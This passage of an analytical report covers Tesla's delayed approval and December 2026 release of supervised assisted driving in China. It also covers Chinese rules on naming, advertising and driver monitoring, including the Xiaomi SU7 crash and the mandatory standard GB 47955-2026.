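| When Tesla gave the date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Approval by the end of 2024 | Missed |
| September 2024 | Launch in the first quarter of 2025 | Limited city-streets release in February; trial paused in March |
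| March 2025 | Full release during 2025 | Missed; Musk spoke of "partial approval" in November |
| November 2025 | Full approval in February or March 2026 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Approval in China and Europe in February | Missed in China |
| April 2026 | Approval in the third quarter of 2026 | Missed |
| 3 December 2026 | Approval in December | Partly approved release began the next day |

Musk gave most of these dates, but the April 2026 target came from Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, on an earnings call. Nearly all the dates depended on regulators whose timetable Tesla did not control, so they reflect Tesla's hopes more than any schedule agreed with Beijing.

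In mid-2026, Tesla gave conflicting accounts of whether supervised FSD had arrived in China. In May the company added China to the markets where it listed supervised FSD and changed the Chinese name to Tesla Assisted Driving. A Tesla account aimed at readers abroad then described FSD as available in China, according to 天天值得买's *突发!特斯拉官宣 FSD 自动驾驶进入中国* (2026), a post by a consumer-advice account. But Tesla's Chinese customer service told a reporter from the business news outlet Jiemian that the company was still seeking approval. Owners who tried their cars also found no general release. Both statements could be defended if "available" meant the limited version that FSD buyers already had.

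According to the same post, Tesla was hiring driver-assistance testers in at least nine cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and Guangzhou, and had updated the FSD pages of its Chinese manual. These were better signs of an approaching launch than the listing, because a company has little reason to pay for local testing of a product it does not expect to release.

### Why approval took so long

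More than 20 months passed between Tesla's promise to owners in March 2025 and the December 2026 release. Regulatory review is the best-supported explanation, because Tesla gave it and Notice No. 45 supports it. An applicant submits its parameters and test evidence, and MIIT then holds a public notice period and a technical review before publishing its approval.

The required review explains why Tesla had to wait, but not why it waited so long. The official explanation gives no time limit for the review. The "deep testing" it describes can last up to 24 months but starts only after a model has its permit, so it cannot account for the delay. Chinese carmakers faced the same notice and still expanded their city-driving functions faster than Tesla. Tesla's system may have performed worse in review, its application may have been late or incomplete, or officials may have treated it more strictly,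 but the public record does not show which.

Data rules probably contributed, though less directly. Local training is not listed as a condition of approval, but the shortage of Chinese training data could cause mistakes in the required tests. The first annex also requires road tests to comply with China's secrecy and surveying laws, so Tesla needed compliant mapping arrangements before it could gather evidence on public roads.

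The idea that Beijing held back approval as a bargaining chip in trade talks with Washington remains speculation. Reuters mentioned no such bargaining in its reports on the pause and the release, and no document or named official supports the idea. China would have had a motive, since Tesla is a prominent American company and Musk had close ties to President Trump. But the explanation is hard to test, because a slow technical review and a deliberate delay would look the same from outside.

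While Tesla sought approval, BYD and Huawei-backed brands offered city navigation on more and more models. Tesla's sales in China fell 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, to 389,905 cars, while electric car sales overall fell 4.7 percent. The software delay may have contributed to the difference, but so may prices and the age of Tesla's models.

### The release of 4 December 2026

On the evening of 4 December 2026, Tesla began sending owners in mainland China software versions 2026.26.300.12 and 2026.14.300.5. According to Tesla's bulletin, as reported by the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, the car can change lanes, choose the correct fork on a route, steer around vehicles and obstacles, and turn left and right, but only in certain situations and under the driver's supervision. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) also lists roundabouts, highway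 ramps, parking and a function for summoning the car. Drivers must take over at highway toll stations.

Several owners told 林 that the update notice listed the software as Version 14, though Reuters could not confirm the version. Tesla had begun releasing Version 15 on 21 November, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), so China received the previous generation if the owners are right.

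界面新闻's *特斯拉辅助驾驶落地中国市场，首批覆盖10款车型* (2026) reported ten eligible variants of the Model 3, Model Y, Model S and Model X. All need the AI4 computer, also called HW4. Tesla excludes cars built before 2023, but a later build date does not guarantee eligibility. Given the February 2024 cutoff for the earlier city-streets update, a 2023 Model 3 probably does not qualify.

Cars with HW3, the older computer, cannot get the new functions through a software update. This excludes some of the owners who have waited longest, because Tesla introduced HW3 in 2019 and advertised it as sufficient for full self-driving. Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that HW3 could not run unsupervised FSD because its memory bandwidth is an eighth of HW4's. On 3 December a shareholder asked whether HW3 owners could transfer their FSD purchase to a new car and get a discount on it. Musk agreed, but gave no amount, date or conditions.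 快科技 does not report whether the offer extends to China.

The price is still 64,000 yuan (about $9,500), and Tesla still offers no subscription. It also removed Enhanced Autopilot from its order page, so new buyers no longer have a cheaper intermediate option.

Tesla estimates on its website that activation will take two to six weeks once the customer has received the car and bought the package, and warns that it may take longer. Some existing owners did not have to wait and livestreamed the installation on Douyin.

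### What "partial approval" establishes

Musk used the phrase "partial approval" at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, when FSD buyers had the limited city-streets version. In December 2026, according to 智通财经, a representative in China used the same phrase for permission to launch the more advanced functions. The approval must have broadened in between, since Tesla released more.

Notice No. 45 has no category called "partial approval". A carmaker either has the permit it needs for a particular update or does not. The phrase may mean that MIIT approved only some models or only some functions. The release fits both readings, since it covers ten variants and excludes toll stations. The phrase could also mean that regulators have allowed this version while still reviewing a later one.

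If Tesla followed the notice, it had filed the December update with both agencies. If city driving counts as a parameter change, following the notice also meant getting a change permit for the eligible models. MIIT publishes its product approvals, so a permit should be on public record, but the news reports of the release do not cite one. They rely on Tesla's website, its update notice and the representative's statement.

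As TechNode notes, neither the software nor the website changes prove that Tesla has the broader approval Musk was still hoping for on 3 December. That approval would not allow the car to drive unsupervised either. Musk expects unsupervised FSD to operate around the world in 2027 and sees regulation as the main obstacle. In China, such a system would be at least Level 3 and would need a permit under the separate class for autonomous driving.

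## Chinese limits on naming and advertising driver assistance

By December 2026 Tesla no longer sold its driver-assistance package in China as Full Self-Driving. Chinese officials had begun to act against such names in early 2025, as carmakers competed for sales by promoting driver assistance as if it were nearly autonomous. That February, BYD began offering "smart driving" features at no extra charge on at least 21 models. In March, Chinese brands held more than 30 launches of such products, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025). Some companies labelled their systems "L2+", "L2+++" or "L2.99999…" to suggest they were almost Level 3, although these labels have no legal or technical basis. In September 2024, an Aito salesperson took both hands off the wheel during a demonstration, and the car collided with a public bus.

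### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing all three people on board. *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025) gives Xiaomi's account of the crash. The car was in navigation-assisted driving at 116 km/h when the system detected a construction barrier and warned that it was slowing down. The driver took over and slowed the car to 97 km/h but could not avoid the barrier. Preliminary reports cited by Sixth Tone suggest that the system was still driving two seconds before the impact.

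A car at 116 km/h covers about 32 metres a second, so the driver had roughly 60 metres left. A car braking hard from that speed needs about that distance to stop, not counting reaction time, so a driver who relied on the system for a warning had almost no chance of stopping in time.

After the crash, industry insiders pointed out that Xiaomi had promoted the SU7's "first-tier intelligent driving technology in China". Xiao adds that the car had no lidar, which probably made it worse at spotting temporary roadblocks. But Tesla's cars also rely on cameras, and TechNode reported that in a test four months later, the Model 3 was much better than its rivals at detecting a construction barrier.

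### What the ministry told carmakers in April 2025

On 16 April, MIIT met nearly 60 representatives, most of them from carmakers. In a short public statement, which SMM's *MIIT* (2025) gives in English, the ministry said carmakers should test driver assistance fully, define its limits, tell customers about them, and avoid exaggerated or false advertising. The statement did not list any forbidden words.

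Reuters saw a transcript of the meeting, which contained much more specific instructions. Officials told carmakers not to use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" in advertisements, and not to test systems on customers' cars through unapproved updates. An attendee confirmed the transcript, according to *China Urges Accurate Ads for Assisted Driving Tech* (Goytia, 2025). Chinese media also reported an instruction to explain abbreviations such as NOA fully in Chinese. The ban on particular words is therefore known from a transcript, not a published rule.

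The broader ban on misleading names predates the crash. The meeting's official purpose was to implement Notice No. 45 of February 2025, whose first annex already forbade names and marketing that imply a driver-assistance system can serve as an autonomous one. The crash probably explains why the ministry treated the matter as urgent.

On 21 April, CAAM and the China Society of Automotive Engineers called on carmakers to use accurate function names and correct any misleading information they had already published. At the Shanghai motor show that week, several companies told Chinese media that they had rushed to revise their promotional material, and many cut back or scrapped their displays of driver assistance.

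The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, also warned of penalties under existing law. A company that publishes misleading advertisements could face a fine of five to ten times what it spent on them. According to Goytia, the company could also lose its licence for a severe violation, and the criminal law allows up to two years in prison if false advertising leads to a traffic accident with casualties.

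### The draft notice of August 2025

On 13 August 2025, SAMR and MIIT opened a further draft notice, on electric and other "new energy" cars, to public comment. The third of its four clauses covers names and claims, and largely repeats the February annex. Carmakers must describe a system's automation level, abilities and limits truthfully and completely. They may not name or market it in a way that suggests customers can treat it as autonomous driving. They should also avoid exaggerating a car's performance in ways that encourage people to drive unreasonably fast.

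The draft mainly adds enforcement. SAMR would inspect advertising more often, investigate jointly with MIIT, and have the technical bodies that work on recalls judge whether a company has oversold its product by comparing its claims with what the car can do. "Full Self-Driving" would be very hard to defend on that test because the system is Level 2. "Autopilot" is less clear, and the draft has no list of banned names to settle it.

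The first clause is about drivers who stop paying attention. Carmakers must put safety advice and instructions prominently in the car's display and phone app, as well as in the manual. The car must detect when drivers let go of the wheel or fall asleep, and respond with measures such as giving spoken warnings, vibrating the steering wheel, slowing down, pulling over or disabling the system. Neither the owner nor the software may switch this monitoring off. SAMR would investigate weak monitoring and could treat it as a defect, which might lead to a recall.

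Under the second clause, carmakers may not send customers insufficiently tested software or use an update to hide a defect. Companies that update often would face extra spot checks, which would affect Tesla more than most carmakers because it relies heavily on updates to improve its cars. The fourth clause adds public criticism for companies that fail to report crashes.

The agencies do not appear to have finalized the notice. Comments closed on 15 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* still listed the draft as under review in June 2026. The naming ban in the February annex applies in the meantime. A mandatory national standard also includes many of the draft's ideas about driver monitoring.

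### The mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026

According to MIIT's account in *The Beijing News*, it started work on the standard in 2024, before both the Xiaomi crash and Tesla's city-streets update. Either event may have influenced the later drafts. The first public consultation ran from 17 September to 15 November 2025, according to SESEC's *Call for Comments on National Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance System*. A second, in April 2026, lasted a week. The many drafters included Tesla's Shanghai company, Xiaomi, BYD and a Huawei affiliate, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). The authorities approved the final text on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

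The standard has separate requirements for three classes of system. The September 2025 draft defines them as follows:

| Class | Where it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic single-lane | Motorways and urban expressways | Keeps the car in one lane that the driver has chosen |
| Basic multi-lane | Motorways and urban expressways | Changes lanes after the driver starts the manoeuvre |
| Navigation-assisted | Any road type the maker declares, including city streets | Follows its lane and can stop the car safely if the driver does not respond; may also change lanes by itself, cross junctions and use roundabouts |

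Each class must pass track tests, road tests and a check of the maker's documents. MIIT says the Chinese standard covers driver monitoring and user information in more detail than R171, the UN regulation for such systems, and adds track scenarios. Under the September draft, a car attempts each track test only once. A single attempt can expose a system that lacks an ability altogether, but passing once reveals little about an error that occurs at one junction in a hundred. The road tests and document check have to catch such errors.

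Under the September draft's rules on driver interaction, the system must check both the driver's hands and gaze whenever it is active above 10 km/h. If it can't check the driver's gaze, the car must not leave its lane. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops. The April 2026 draft also locks drivers out of the system for a set period if they let go of the wheel or look away too many times.

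Drivers must also read the instructions and complete training before using the system, and confirm from time to time that they still understand it, according to the overseas edition of *People's Daily*. The September draft required the car to check that the driver had completed the reading and training before it activated the system.

### What the standard will ask of Tesla

Tesla's city driving belongs in the navigation-assisted class, which has the most requirements. Several rules in the September draft match errors that Tesla drivers reported in 2025, though the final wording may differ:

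| Reported error | Rule in the September 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Crossing a solid line to change lanes | No lane change across a solid line |
| Using a bus lane at the wrong time | Recognise reserved lanes and stay out during restricted hours; if already in one, alert the driver and move out |
| Entering a bicycle lane at a junction | Respond safely to lanes reserved for other road users |
| Running a red light | Respond safely to traffic lights |
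| Changing into the oncoming lane | No lane changes into oncoming lanes; the car may enter one to pass an obstacle only if it has room and time to return |

Some of these rules, including the one on traffic lights, apply only to signals and markings that the system has detected. Tesla warns in its December 2026 release notes that the system may misread traffic lights and road signs. A car that runs a red light it failed to detect could break traffic law without clearly breaking the traffic-light rule, so how well the rule prevents such failures depends largely on how demanding the tests are.

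The draft also specifies how much room the car must leave when it changes lanes. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 40 km/h is about to move in front of a car approaching at 60 km/h, which it has tracked for at least a second. The other driver must be able to continue at the same speed for 0.4 seconds, then brake no harder than 3 m/s² until the speeds match, and still be one second behind. This requires a gap of about 18 metres when the Tesla starts to cross the line. In AutoLab's drives, the Tesla often failed to change lanes in time for a turn when another car was alongside. Tesla cannot fix this by letting the car accept smaller gaps, so the software has to start changing lanes earlier.

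Other requirements should be easier to meet. Tesla can keep excluding motorway toll stations if the car warns the driver before it reaches one. Tesla already tells drivers in its release notes to keep both hands on the wheel, and it monitors them through the cabin camera. The training check and the lockout may need more work.

Tesla began its December 2026 release four weeks before the standard takes effect. MIIT's account gives no separate deadline for models already on sale, so it is unclear whether the ten eligible variants must comply from 1 January or from a later date.

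### From FSD to Tesla Assisted Driving

Tesla moved away from the FSD name in stages. In February 2025 it released the city-streets features under the Autopilot name and called the paid package "FSD intelligent assisted driving", a name it used again for the March trial. Tesla gave no reason, but MIIT and SAMR issued the naming ban the same week as the February release, which fits CarNewsChina's guess that Tesla had the regulator in mind.

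In late May 2026 Tesla adopted the name Tesla Assisted Driving throughout China, according to 东方财富网's *特斯拉辅助驾驶功能终落地，通过OTA向用户推送* (2026). The new name contains neither "FSD" nor "intelligent". Reuters reported on AsiaOne that regulators had requested the change, but did not specify which regulators or when. 东方财富网 says that the aim was to fit local regulatory expectations and that the product took the same name in the European Union. Tesla may therefore have wanted one name that would satisfy officials in both markets. The change came 13 months after the April 2025 meeting, so the instructions given there cannot by themselves explain its timing.

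Tesla's sales staff still use the old name. *特斯拉FSD将向中国车主陆续推送，定位L2级辅助驾驶* (白, 2026) reported that they messaged owners on 4 December 2026 about a limited-time "FSD transfer". Owners who take delivery of a new Tesla by 31 March 2027 can move their existing FSD purchase to it. The offer extends to China the kind of transfer that Musk had agreed to at the shareholder meeting a day earlier. It helps owners whose cars cannot run the new software only if they buy another Tesla.

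Tesla's Chinese website uses the new name. On the day of the release, its home page opened with a video of the system driving on Chinese roads and a button for booking a test drive, according to the news portal Phoenix. The site describes the system as helping in most driving situations under the driver's supervision. That is a much more modest claim than "full self-driving", though a video of a faultless drive may still make viewers overconfident.

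Chinese regulators' only reported action against the product's name was to ask Tesla to change it. Reports on the change mention no fine, formal order or owner's lawsuit over FSD claims. Tesla's safety statistics could cause it more trouble than the name. Reuters has reported that Tesla exaggerated when it described FSD as ten times safer than human drivers, a figure it used to lobby European regulators. A similar claim in Chinese advertising could be challenged under the existing ban on false advertising.

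### Does a plainer name make drivers more careful?

The case for stricter naming is that people who believe a car drives itself will pay less attention to the road. Chinese police say some users sleep, eat or use their phones while driver assistance is on. *Research on the Latest Domestic and Foreign Regulations of Automobile Products* (Yang, Zhu and Wen, 2025) lists misuse among the new risks of navigation-assisted driving. Zhao Chunzhang of the consultancy RIES told Yicai that overly aggressive marketing carries serious safety risks.

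This evidence shows that drivers misuse these systems, but not that the names cause the misuse. The Aito salesperson who let go of the wheel presumably knew what the system was called and what it could do. The Xiaomi driver took over, but too late. Drivers may also become careless through experience, because a system that has handled the same commute fifty times seems trustworthy whatever its name. A new official name also has limited influence while owners, journalists and Tesla's own sales staff keep saying "FSD". Monitoring and lockouts affect behavior more directly because they work regardless of what the driver believes.

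Carmakers object that the rules raise costs and slow development. The naming rules cost little, because companies had to rush to rewrite their displays before the Shanghai show only once. Testing and approval are far more expensive. It is unclear how much of Tesla's long wait was due to the rules. Slower updates can also harm safety if they delay a fix for a known error.

Driver assistance has kept spreading under the rules. In 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance and more than 30 percent had navigation-assisted driving, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Adoption might have been faster without the rules, but with these figures it is hard to argue that the rules seriously harmed the industry. Requiring plain names puts so little burden on carmakers that it is probably worthwhile even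 on weak evidence. The more burdensome requirements need stronger evidence, which could come from the crash reports carmakers have had to file since 2025 if the agencies published them along with the distance driven.
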